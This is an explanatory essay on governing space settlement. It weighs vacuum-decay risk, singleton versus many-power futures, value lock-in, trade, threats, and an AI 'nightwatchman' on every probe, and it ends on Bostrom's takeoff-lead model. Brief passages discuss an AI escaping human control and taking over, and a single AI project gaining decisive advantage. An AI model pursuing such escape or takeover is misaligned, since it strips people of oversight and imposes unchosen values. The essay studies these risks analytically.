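If p is one in a billion, this chance is 0.1% for a million settlements, 63% for a billion and 99.995% for ten billion. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (JordanStone, 2026) calls the idea that our universe has this weakness the "Vulnerable Universe hypothesis", a name taken from a blogger.

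Ord, commenting on Stone's first post, compared this danger with the usual argument that spreading out makes humanity safer. In his example, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the planets that fail. The risk of losing every planet is about 10% per century with one planet, but about seven in a million with six, because six are very unlikely to fail all at once. Beyond six, the risk rises again, reaching 63% per century with a million planets. To keep the total at 1% with 100 billion settled systems, each system's chance of destroying them all would have to be about one in ten trillion.

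These calculations assume that each settlement's risk is independent. If ten billion settlements all relied on the same safeguards, and those safeguards had a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the total risk would be 1%. The laws of physics are also the same for everyone. If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, ten billion attempts won't change that, so someone who accepts the 25% estimate should put the total risk from vacuum decay at no more than 25%. Stone calls disaster inevitable if such dangers are real, but explained in the comments that the "probably" in the post's title meant just over 50%.

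Ord thought that risk depended more on the number of separate governments than on the number of people. Doubling the number of self-governing systems might double the risk, even though doubling the population of a well-governed system need not. The same total population could therefore be much safer under a few careful governments, or with an AI on every probe to enforce common rules, than under billions of independent governments.

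### Suffering behind strong defences

If each settlement can destroy only itself, a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin for each means an expected loss of one billionth of the settlements, however many there are. Defence dominance helps keep disasters local in this way, but it also protects settlements where terrible things happen. If one settlement in a million were run by someone who filled it with suffering minds, there would be about 10,000 of these among ten billion settlements, and outsiders could do very little about them.

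Aviel Parrack, another of Stone's commenters, had long opposed strong government in space for fear of tyranny, and thought easy defence would be enough to protect good societies. Parrack came to doubt this after imagining a fleet sent to stop eternal torture in a star system that nobody could invade. Parrack now thinks some form of common government may be necessary whether attack or defence has the advantage, unless good societies win by default.

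Ćirković had criticised Torres for raising a similar fear without counting the happy minds that settlers might also create. On that view, 10,000 terrible systems among ten billion good ones would be a very small share. But Parrack found the collapse of even one star system unbearable, because a single system could hold so many lives.

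## What might a single power do wrong with cosmic resources?

A single power could build the same rules into every probe before launch, so that nobody could fill a star system with suffering, and give every settlement the same safeguards against vacuum decay. With no rivals to race or fear, it could wait until its technology was good, use its resources slowly and put almost none of them into weapons. Bostrom points out that arms races use up resources even when they don't lead to war. A single power could also change what competition rewards inside its territory, so that people no longer evolved towards values nobody had chosen.

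Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "wise singleton", a power that is patient, careful about threats to its survival, well coordinated and free of opponents. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to one chapter, such a power would need no more than human intelligence to take over much of the accessible universe. The guide estimates that these resources could support at least 10<sup>85</sup> computing operations, enough to simulate 10<sup>58</sup> human lives.

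The argument depends on the word "wise". In a 1998 mailing-list post, Bostrom explained that the idea of a singleton had more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind, and that Hanson's race was incompatible with it because the race would be wasteful. He wrote that the idea did not specify what a singleton would be efficient for.

### Would it ever leave home?

A single power with no reason to hurry might never settle distant space. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that a strong world government would be tempted to ban interstellar settlement beyond some manageable distance. Human organisations have kept growing, and most people want governments to do more about large problems. Within a few centuries, a world government might be managing economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values. Independent colonies would threaten that control,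 because they could drop the rules, multiply without limit and undercut industries at home. They would also lower the status of the central government's leaders.

The government could try to control its colonies instead, but Hanson thinks the distances make this very hard. Colonists could not wait for approval of every decision, and including them as equals in government would slow it down drastically. If even one colony broke away and kept expanding, the policy could fail despite the government's control of all the others. A ban avoids that risk but leaves the civilisation weak if it meets aliens who did expand. Hanson expects such a meeting in roughly a billion years, which may be too far off to sway a government with more immediate worries.

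One reader doubted that any ban could last, pointing out that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. Launching a probe in secret would at first be much harder than crossing a border. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes needs 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules, more than humanity now uses in a year. But once the Dyson swarm they propose existed, a group with a billionth of its power could collect enough energy to launch a probe in four hours. To enforce the ban, the government would have to watch every large user of energy, or keep energy scarce.

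How much a ban on settling space would leave unused depends on how long it lasted. By Ord's figures, a ban that failed after a million years would put only about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach. But the people who broke it would then settle the rest, and they might be the ones who cared most about growth. A ban that never failed would leave nearly everything unused. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, notes that some environmentalists, and some people whose main concern is suffering, might want to keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve.

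Hanson's argument also assumes that a government can't trust the settlers it sends. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests a way round this. Each craft could carry an advanced AI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and radio telescopes to receive further instructions. If the AI reliably enforced the home government's laws in every colony, the government would have much less reason to ban settlement. But it could also use the AI to make its own values permanent.

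### How one set of values could last for ever

Forethought describes how this might work. The government trains an AI to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, then gives it authority over the machines that serve as police and army. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. The essay compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

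Rulers could also avoid death, which has always limited how long they could hold power. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If most new minds are artificial, a later ruler might not need police or spies, because the ruler could design those minds to approve of the regime and never rebel.

A ruler doesn't need all of this technology at the start. A ruler who is secure for ten years could use them to become secure for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. Twenty-seven such periods, each twice as long as the last, would add up to more than a billion years. A regime with a 95% chance of surviving each period would have a one-in-four chance of surviving them all.

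The ruler might be a person, or an AI that had escaped human control. An AI that took over would probably build a growing civilisation of its own, so space might still be filled, but with things that nobody on Earth would have chosen. The essay argues that humans who seize power tend to be more sadistic, narcissistic and manipulative than average, so they are more likely to do something terrible, such as torturing their enemies for fun. A takeover carried out with AI might reward technical foresight more than cruelty, which would weaken this argument but not refute it.

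Even with superintelligent advisers, a ruler might not work out what is best and do it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons for this doubt, though it reports that a surprising number of people who read earlier drafts believed such a ruler would eventually succeed. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that a ruler would learn them and not care, or would prefer not to learn them. If there are none, and what is good depends on what each person would want after long thought, there is no particular reason for two people to reach the same conclusions. Even if they start with similar views, they may disagree more the longer they think.

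Enormous wealth would not necessarily make a ruler generous either. Someone who owned billions of galaxies could satisfy their own needs and spend most of the galaxies on others, but today's billionaires give away relatively little. Forethought estimates that they give roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth of about $16 trillion could earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit. A ruler might want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines.

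Lock-in could happen without a single ruler. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims each one first may keep it for ever. Countries could also bind themselves permanently with AI-enforced treaties. But with many powers, several sets of values would last instead of one.

### How an honest mistake could lose most of the value

Even a kind and careful ruler might get something important wrong. Forethought imagines a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all free and wonderfully happy, with no wars and an unspoilt Earth. But if the value of a future is proportional to the number of good lives in it, even a society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

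Such a society could get more than size wrong. It might treat its digital minds as property, or give them votes and lose whatever was distinctively valuable about human aims. It might fill its territory with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster if those matter for their own sake. If only conscious experience matters, it might instead waste most of its resources on rich, varied lives. A civilisation able to design any kind of mind would have to choose between these theories of what makes a life good. People today rarely have to, because health, money and education are good according to nearly all of them.

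To show how much one mistake could matter, the essay treats the value of the future as a product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. A society that scores 0.9 on five factors achieves 59% of the maximum. If one of those scores drops to 0.1, it achieves under 7%. When all five scores are random, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum, and even a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 3.4%.

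The model produces this result because it multiplies the five scores. If the value of a future were their average, the typical future would be worth 50%, and one failure could lower the value by at most a fifth of the maximum. Multiplying makes sense for some pairs of factors, such as the number of lives and how good each one is, but less clearly for others, such as happiness and variety.

Forethought measures the value of a future by the gambles a person would accept. A future is less than half as good as the best one if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Someone who would rather keep the common-sense utopia than take that gamble thinks it is more than half as good as the best future. According to the essay, most such easygoing views are hard to defend, though the opposite conclusion is not intuitively obvious. In *Better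 Futures*, the series that includes these essays, MacAskill (2025) assumes for illustration that a future in which humanity survives would be less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones, and says this is close to his own view.

Several independent powers could make these mistakes too. A single power is more dangerous mainly because everyone would make the same mistake at once.

### Who would correct it?

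Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when one state among many goes wrong. Its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and its people can leave. Inventions from abroad may reach it, and more successful societies can inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Bostrom thought it might last for ever with good enough surveillance or mind control.

Technological stagnation would matter less the longer the singleton lasted, because a civilisation that has discovered nearly everything useful has little left to invent. Moral stagnation would matter more, because people often improve their views when somebody argues with them, and a dictator need never hear an opposing argument. New generations may also bring new ideas, as Max Planck thought they did in science, but a ruler could prevent this by designing them to agree.

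Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders. A superintelligent one could even use evolution to make them more varied. MacAskill describes a similar aim, "viatopia", for people who don't yet know what the best future is. In a viatopia, the risk of a permanent catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully while keeping their options open. A singleton could provide all this, but it would have to tolerate experiments that might prove it wrong. Rivals put pressure on a ruler whether or not it wants them to, though a society that overtakes its neighbours may be stronger but no better than they are.

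### What several powers could gain by trading

Rivals with different values can also trade. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argued that they may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one of them takes everything. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both get almost everything they want.

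Such a bargain works because the majority is easy to satisfy. When every side's wants grow in proportion to its resources, they gain much less from trade. They could create a "hybrid good" that serves two aims at once, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But if two equal powers each own a galaxy, even a perfect hybrid can only double what each gets, because neither can do better than having both galaxies put to its own ideal use. Similar values can make trade harder, since two groups that care only about worship, but of different gods, may find no hybrid.

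Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how agreement could bring much larger gains. In its example, a million people own a galaxy each. Everyone values a galaxy of simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations of strangers, and places almost no value on copies of anybody else. Without an agreement, they all make copies of themselves. If they all agreed to build happy civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, and so be a thousand times better off.

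The bargain needs a large number of people. It also needs a way to enforce it, because each person would do best by copying themselves while everyone else built civilisations. In another of Forethought's examples, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, and each values copies of themselves five billion times as much as happy strangers. A dictator with all the money would spend none of it on strangers, and neither would 10 billion people acting separately. If those people could bind one another to contribute, they would spend $99 trillion on strangers and the rest on their own basic needs.

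Forethought concludes that power should be widely shared, but under a government that can tax its citizens to fund goods they vote for. If that government covered everyone, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The result depends on people sharing at least one good aim and caring about it in roughly the way assumed in the examples. If people always gave a fixed share of their income to such aims, as they more or less do today, the bargain would not increase their spending on them.

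Trade also can't deliver something that nobody wants. Suppose one person in a million would, after enough thought, want what is really best. If ten rulers shared the universe and were no wiser than anyone else, the chance that any of them wanted it would be about 1 in 100,000. If 10 billion people each owned a share, about 10,000 of them would want it and could bargain for it. So ten rival empires would be little better than one in this respect. A democratic singleton might do better than either, if the majority didn't ban whatever the minority cared about.

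Threats are the other obstacle. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. Forethought warns that good people may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they own even if nobody ever carried one out. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, threats carried out with a small part of all resources could cancel most of the good done with the rest.

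### Putting numbers on the choice

Let *p* be the chance that a single power has good values, *s* the share of resources that good values would hold among many powers, and *w* the fraction of all resources that rivalry would waste. Suppose at first that value is proportional to resources, and that territory held by bad values is worth nothing. A single power then has an expected value of *p*, and many powers have a value of (1 − *w*)*s*. One power is better if

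*p* > (1 − *w*)*s*

If *p* and *s* are equal, one power is better whenever rivals waste anything, but the advantage may be very small. If both are 0.3 and rivals waste 1%, many powers get 29.7% of the possible value and a single power gets 30% in expectation, so lowering *p* to 0.29 would reverse the answer. If rivals waste 90% and *s* is still 0.3, one power would be better even if its chance of good values were only 4%. Sandberg's calculations put the wasted share, *w*, close to zero for settlers who fly directly to distant galaxies, but it could be large if they make many short hops.

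In the table, *p* and *s* stay at 0.3 and the other assumptions change one at a time, except in the last row, which includes both trade and threats. The figures are percentages of the best possible value.

| Assumption | One power | Many, 1% waste | Many, 20% waste | Many, 90% waste | One power is better if waste exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to resources | 30 | 29.7 | 24 | 3 | 0% |
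| Diminishing returns | 30 | 54 | 49 | 17 | 70% |
| Trade | 30 | 44 | 35 | 4 | 32% |
| Trade and threats | 30 | 23 | 18 | 2 | any level |

In the second row, value grows with the square root of resources, so 30% of the resources yields 55% of the value. A guaranteed 30% is then much better than a 30% chance of everything. Forethought doubts that many plausible moral views work like this. If there is a limit on the value of the whole universe, humanity's part is so small that its value would still be almost proportional to its resources. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, a society could miss most of the possible value by putting one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources to bad use, which is about one star among all those within reach. Many independent powers would be very unlikely to keep bad use below that level, so on this view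 diminishing returns would favour a single good power.

The third row assumes that trade gives good values a fifth of what they could have got from everyone else's territory. In the last row, rivals also use 2% of the remaining resources to carry out threats, and each unit used this way does ten times as much harm as it could have done good. Ten is the top of MacAskill's tentative range for how much more heavily suffering should count than happiness. With 1% waste, threats would cancel the advantage of trade once they took up about 1.3% of the remaining resources. A cruel dictator could do the same kind of damage. In the last row with 1% waste, many powers would again be better if a single power had more than about a 36% chance of using 2% of all resources for cruelty.

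The assumption that territory under bad values does neither good nor harm also matters. If such territory did harm equal to more than 43% of the good done by territory under good values, the average territory would be worse than empty. With *p* and *s* equal, waste would then be a benefit, and the race would be better than a singleton.

There is no strong reason to expect *p* and *s* to be equal. MacAskill sees no reason why people with the right moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force, which suggests that the chance of a conqueror having good values is no higher than the share of contestants who have them. The chance could well be lower if ruthlessness helps contestants win. But Carlsmith fears that competition among many powers could also reduce *s*. The chance of a permanent ban on settlement lowers *p* too. If a well-meaning single power had a one-in-three chance of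 imposing a ban, *p* would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and many powers would be better even with 20% waste.

Powers that can enforce a bargain over how to use their galaxies could probably also enforce one against racing for them, so a world with plenty of trade should have little waste. If they can't enforce either, they may lose the gains from trade and waste resources racing.

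## Could independent settlements be held to common rules?

Separate powers that kept to common rules could avoid the race without any of them ruling the others. Whether such a world would count as multipolar depends on what "singleton" means. In the online exchange about *Relativistic Colonization*, the person who had defended the idea of a singleton finally suggested that it might be better to define a singleton by its results.

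### Judging a future by its results

The suggestion was tentative and had two versions. Under the first, a singleton rules a future to the extent that nothing pushes people towards outcomes nobody wants. Under the second, a future counts as a singleton if it lies on or near the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no one can gain unless someone else loses. A race for the stars falls short of the frontier because both racers would gain if they both stopped.

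This definition makes coordination a matter of degree and avoids counting agents, which the post's author thought arbitrary. It is also close to what Bostrom had in mind in 1998, when he was still looking for a good definition and excluded Hanson's race because it was wasteful. But Bostrom's later definition is about what an agency has the power to do, and a powerful agency can still get poor results. In the table, two powers share a territory worth 100.

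| What happens | First power gets | Second power gets | Singleton by results? | Singleton by Bostrom's 2005 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race, as in the contest model | 25 | 25 | No | No |
| Both hold back, but either could start racing | 50 | 50 | Yes | No |
| A treaty that neither can break divides the territory | 50 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| One conquers the other at almost no cost | 100 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
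| A common government spends 60 on running itself | 20 | 20 | No | Yes |

Bostrom acknowledged that some singletons would lose a lot to extra layers of bureaucracy, and the last row is an extreme case of this problem.

The definition by results ignores who gets what. Conquest meets it as well as a fair split does, because the loser could gain only at the winner's expense. Whether a future meets the definition also depends on who is left to have wishes. If locusts wiped out everyone else and then burned every galaxy exactly as they wished, that future would be on the frontier too.

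It would also be hard to apply, because one would have to know what everybody in a given future wanted and every bargain they could have made. By Sandberg's figures, settlers who raced directly to distant galaxies would use up almost none of the resources they were racing for, so they might seem close to the frontier without any government. But if they also failed to strike the kind of bargain in Forethought's example of a million galaxy owners, each might end up with a thousandth of what was possible. Good results can also be temporary, as in the second row of the table, where the peace lasts only until one side changes its mind. Asking who could enforce common rules is a more useful way to find out whether settlements would keep to them.

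### Why a distant capital can't keep order

Governments on Earth keep order largely by finding out about crimes and punishing them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that this can't work between galaxies. If somebody conquered a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, the news would take 2.5 million years to arrive, and a fleet sent in response would take at least as long to get there.

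It is also unclear who would send the fleet. Suppose that punishing the conqueror takes 20 units of resources, and that the deterrent effect is worth 1 unit to the settlers of each of a hundred neighbouring galaxies. Together they would gain 80 units by acting, but the settlers of any one galaxy would lose 19 by acting alone. Each group would rather leave the punishment to others and strengthen its own defences. If defence is much easier than attack, conquests should be rare, but the same advantage would protect settlers who break other rules from punishment.

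Agreements between distant settlements would also be hard to check. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to make some "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and in return Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl probably looks much like one running hedonium. Even if Earl could see that Andy was cheating, he would find out only after keeping his own side of the bargain for more than two million years.

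The delay alone might not ruin the bargain. Suppose each side values what it receives at twice what it gives, and stops giving as soon as it sees the other cheat. Cheating would bring Andy 2.5 million years of benefits without giving anything in return. He would still gain more by being honest if the exchange could otherwise last more than five million years, which is a short time for someone who plans to own a galaxy for billions of years. This works only if Andy cares as much about the distant future as about the present and Earl can check what Andy's computers are doing, which is probably the harder condition to meet.

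### How much delay can a government survive?

Forethought credits Kevin Kohler with observing that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A radio signal travels a quarter of a light year in that time, far enough to reach every planet in the Solar System but only a seventeenth of the way to the nearest star. Forethought adds that nobody knows how quickly an empire's unity declines as the delay grows.

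Three months can't be a strict limit, because an empire can survive longer delays if the capital doesn't try to decide very much. Spain held the Philippines for more than three hundred years, although in the early period a letter to Madrid and the reply took three to five years. The colony's cities and religious orders sent agents on long and dangerous journeys to plead for them at court, and the Crown relied heavily on their reports.

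Ćirković was more optimistic in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He considered delays of years or decades comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer, and expected serious trouble only when messages took thousands of years. A century is the same share of a 32,000-year life as three months is of an 80-year life. But the technology that lets minds live that long might also make the wait feel much longer. If settlers are digital minds that think a thousand times faster than people, a message from the nearest star will seem to them to take more than 4,000 years.

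In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) expects delays to force even the first interstellar missions to be somewhat independent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to continuously supervise their private companies in space, and gives states a right to visit one another's installations if they allow visits in return. But an inspector travelling at a quarter of light speed would need 17 years to reach the nearest star.

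The expansion of space limits how far a signal can travel. By Ord's figures, a signal that leaves now can cover at most 16.5 billion light years, even if it travels for ever. If a probe has to go out and something has to come back, the two journeys share that distance. The table assumes that everything travels at almost the speed of light, with no delay on arrival.

| What the settlers and the home government want to do | Crossings | Farthest possible distance, in light years | Galaxies within it |
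|---|---|---|---|
| Send a probe | 1 | 16.5 billion | 20 billion |
| Send a probe and get a report or cargo back | 2 | 8.3 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Send a probe, collect its settlers' votes and tell them the result | 3 | 5.5 billion | 740 million |

A government near Earth could therefore never hear from seven eighths of the galaxies it settled. Settlers in only one galaxy in 27 could take part in even one vote counted near Earth and learn the result.

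Torres argued that settlers with no common ruler could not rule out a catastrophic war. Some scholars think trade or shared democracy keeps the peace between countries, but Torres saw no guarantee that colonies would trade or be democratic. The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) replies that settlers so far apart might not need a government, because isolation itself might prevent conflict. People usually fight over something they both want, and colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little reason to care what happens 200 light years away.

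This is a reasonable answer to the fear of constant war among established colonies. It doesn't help while unclaimed galaxies remain, because all the colonies want them. It also does nothing about a colony that tortures its own inhabitants or triggers a disaster that spreads to everyone else.

### Bringing the resources home

A government that can't rule distant colonies might decide not to found any. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, written for the consultancy Arb Research, responds to Kohler's argument that governing more than the nearest few stars is practically impossible. It suggests sending machines that can mine a star system and ship the resources home but can't, or reliably won't, start a society of their own. The machines could copy themselves and move on to other stars. Everyone would still live under one government in the Solar System, so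 there would be no independent colonies to go to war.

Sending equipment to mine distant resources and ship them home, instead of founding colonies, would appeal most to rulers who want power, since a colony they can't govern adds nothing to it. Rulers who want the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible might prefer colonies, which can use resources on the spot, though even they might worry that the colonists' values would change. The plan makes sense only for a government that expects to still exist when the cargo arrives, and mining equipment would probably be harder to defend than an established colony.

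The author had no scientific training and had spent only a few days on the idea, but a colleague who knew aerospace engineering saw no reason in principle why it would fail. Suppose a cargo ship speeds up and stops by burning part of its cargo in perfect engines that turn matter into light. The share of the cargo that arrives is (1 − *v*)/(1 + *v*), where *v* is the ship's cruising speed as a share of light speed. At a tenth of light speed, the ship would burn about 18% of its cargo. The trip from the far side of the Milky Way would take about 750,000 years, which a patient government might accept.

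The plan loses much more beyond our neighbourhood. Even cargo returning at nearly the speed of light could come from only an eighth of the reachable galaxies. If it travelled at a tenth of light speed to save fuel, it could come from only about 15 million galaxies, less than a thousandth of the total.

A commenter objected that colonists' values might be made permanent, and the author agreed that this would make colonies more attractive. The mining plan similarly requires the government to trust its machines to keep obeying for millions of years, because a machine that can build an industry at every star it reaches has most of what it needs to found a colony. A government that could build a machine that trustworthy could also send one with colonists to enforce the law.

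### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought proposes that each settlement have a superintelligent AI that could stop violations of common rules before they happened, so nobody would need to punish them from another galaxy. The proposal is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and organises defence. Forethought took the idea from a passing remark in the space supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and notes that others had suggested similar schemes before.

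The nightwatchman would enforce a few rules everywhere. These would forbid settlers from seizing others' resources, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Settlers would govern themselves in everything else.

Every probe leaving the Solar System would have to carry a nightwatchman, except perhaps very slow ones and those unable to copy themselves. The requirement would have to be in force before anyone launched a craft that could win a race for space or set off a disaster for everyone, such as vacuum decay. Nightwatchmen sent later might be unable to catch or overpower the settlers. Forethought would accept a delay so that people could choose the rules carefully and find out which dangers are physically possible. Little would be lost by waiting, because galaxies move out of reach so slowly.

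At its destination, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over the colony. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligent AIs, which would have to share its aims or be unable to interfere with it. Any probe leaving for another star would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman and comply with rules against wasteful racing. The copy would do the same job at the next star, so settlers there would be subject to the same rules from the time they arrived.

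The nightwatchmen could also help with trade. If Earl and Andy both agreed, the nightwatchman in each galaxy could inspect the computers there to make sure the galaxy's owner kept the bargain. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for scientific research, defence against aliens or other projects that benefit everyone.

Forethought asks for 100% reliability, by which it means that the expected number of failures, over all settlements and all time, is far below one. To keep the expected total to 0.01 failures across 10<sup>22</sup> settled star systems, each nightwatchman could have only a one in 10<sup>24</sup> chance of ever failing. Forethought thinks backups, error correction and mathematical proofs that the software meets its specification might make this possible, though not today.

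### Changing the rules and switching off

Legitimate authorities could send the nightwatchmen new rules if people voted to forbid something else or discovered a new way to destroy the universe, and every nightwatchman would adopt the rules when they arrived. Forethought doesn't specify who would vote. It expects few updates about new dangers because science should be nearly complete before settlement begins.

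Updates would also reach fewer places over time. An update sent from Earth a billion years from now would miss about a fifth of the galaxies that a probe leaving today could reach. People there would live under the last rules they received, unless the code let them change it themselves.

The nightwatchmen might eventually switch themselves off, once settlers had claimed every reachable star and, ideally, the expansion of space had carried the galaxies out of contact with one another. A disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the rest. Forethought points out that most lives might be lived after that, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But nobody would then stop a ruler from causing enormous suffering.

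Switching off would also leave each galaxy exposed to its own inhabitants, because gravity keeps its stars together. With billions of independent systems in one galaxy, even a tiny chance of each triggering vacuum decay could add up to near certainty that one would. If physics permits such a disaster, switching off would be safe only in galaxies whose people had found another way to prevent it.

### What might go wrong

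Forethought's first worry is that people might lock in a bad code. A code that covered too much and was hard to change could permanently stop moral and social progress, while dangerous groups could get round a code that covered too little or rewrite one that was easy to change. Forethought still thinks its plan may be close to the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe. The alternatives it mentions are filling the universe with hedonium, which would end all variety, or letting a wise AI make every important decision.

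Even a rule that sounds harmless, such as protecting property, could have this effect. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to a future in which the wealth people hold when advanced AI arrives becomes permanent ownership of galaxies. A thousand galaxies can power a mind for about a thousand times as long as one can, so those who started out poorer would die far sooner. One commenter feared that the rich would also use their property to change the laws in their favour. A nightwatchman that protected property perfectly would protect this division too, unless the code treated the first owners' claims as temporary or limited what they could buy and sell.

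Every settlement might also share the same software flaw, and the flawed machines would be stronger than anyone who could correct them. Forethought considers using several designs to enforce the same rules, but points out that using more designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, using one design leaves a 1% chance that every settlement is unprotected. With ten designs, there is almost no chance that all of them fail, but a 9.6% chance that at least one does.

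Whether it is safer to use one nightwatchman design or several depends on the danger. One faulty design is enough to let somebody trigger vacuum decay, so using ten designs instead of one would make that risk almost ten times as high. If the flaw instead turned nightwatchmen into tyrants, using ten designs would usually confine the tyranny to a tenth of the settlements. Each probe could also carry three nightwatchmen of different designs that acted only when at least two agreed. If each design had a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least two were faulty would be about 0.03%, provided that their flaws were independent and no nightwatchman could overpower the others.

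The nightwatchman must also detect anyone building superweapons, launching spacecraft or trying to disable it, which might mean watching every large industrial site in every star system. Some people would consider this surveillance incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought replies that enforcement could be narrow, and that the nightwatchman could watch some things less closely than others. Checks against vacuum decay would have to be extremely thorough, but taxes would need less monitoring because a few people avoiding them would do little harm.

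The rule against suffering makes it harder to keep surveillance narrow. Launching a fleet takes a huge amount of energy, which a nightwatchman could monitor without knowing much about anyone's private life. But to find out whether minds inside a computer are suffering, the nightwatchman would have to examine what the computer is running. If most people are digital, that means examining their homes and perhaps their thoughts. A mathematical proof can show that an AI follows a specification, but somebody would first have to specify what counts as suffering.

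Forethought would not trust any present government with such powers, because tools for finding terrorists can also find political opponents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably do one limited job and nothing else. If such guarantees turn out to be impossible, Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan.

### Would this be a singleton?

The nightwatchmen would have the powers that Bostrom's definition requires. They would be stronger than anyone else in their star systems, so nobody could threaten their supremacy, and they would control territory by deciding who could settle where. They might never collect a tax, but they could stop others from forcibly taxing a neighbouring system.

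A universe under the nightwatchmen's control would be a singleton, even if every star system had its own laws and way of life. Bostrom's examples of singletons include a self-enforcing moral code and a machine that guarantees security from the background, and the nightwatchmen resemble both. They would therefore count as a single agency, though this may seem odd because most of these billions of machines can never consult one another.

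A civilization policed by nightwatchmen might not remain a singleton. Because updates spread no faster than light, nightwatchmen a million light years apart could be enforcing versions of the rules written a million years apart. They would need a fixed way to settle conflicts between old and new rules, or they would become rivals. Powerful aliens within reach would also end the singleton. Once galaxies lost contact, each could be a separate singleton, since Bostrom accepted that many singletons can exist if they are too far apart to affect one another. If the nightwatchmen then switched off, a galaxy whose star systems were all independent would be multipolar.

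It is less clear how good the results would be. The nightwatchmen would stop the race and make trade easier, which would bring everyone closer to the Pareto frontier. But settlers could still compete wastefully within their own systems, and without taxes they might never fund projects that benefit them all.

Settlement could therefore combine one power with many. A single authority could control a few matters while independent societies decided everything else, and many powers could design that authority together. But those powers would have to include everyone able to launch a probe. Once a Dyson swarm existed, even a small group could launch a probe, and a single fast one without a nightwatchman could found a line of settlements not bound by the common rules.

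Somebody would therefore need enough control over the whole Solar System to stop such a launch before settlement began. Haqq-Misra expects major spacefaring states to resist any new body with authority over them, partly because the United States and several other countries stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, which gave an international authority control over deep-seabed mining. He offers this only as a working hypothesis. States that understood what an unpoliced probe could do might have stronger reasons to accept such a body than they had to accept international control of seabed mining.

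## Would a fast takeoff, or a lead in space industry, leave one power in charge?

People who hope for a fast takeoff expect a single AI project to get so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Such a project could stop anyone from launching a probe without a nightwatchman.

### What a six-month lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and its nearest rival. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leader finishes before the rival starts and probably gains a decisive strategic advantage. If the takeoff lasts many years, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets an overwhelming lead.

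To estimate the gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed over, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads. The slower country was between one month and five years behind. These gaps are mostly longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and AI becomes a thousand times as capable during the takeoff, improving by the same percentage every month. The table compares the two projects at the moment the leader finishes.

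| Length of takeoff | Where the rival is | Leader's AI compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Three months from starting | 1,000 times as capable |
| 1 year | Halfway through | 32 times as capable |
| 5 years | Nine tenths of the way through | 2 times as capable |

Progress may not be so even. In Bostrom's model, an AI's speed of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. People do most of the work until a "crossover", after which the AI contributes more than they do. In one of his examples, an AI doubles its ability every 18 months before the crossover. After it, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months.

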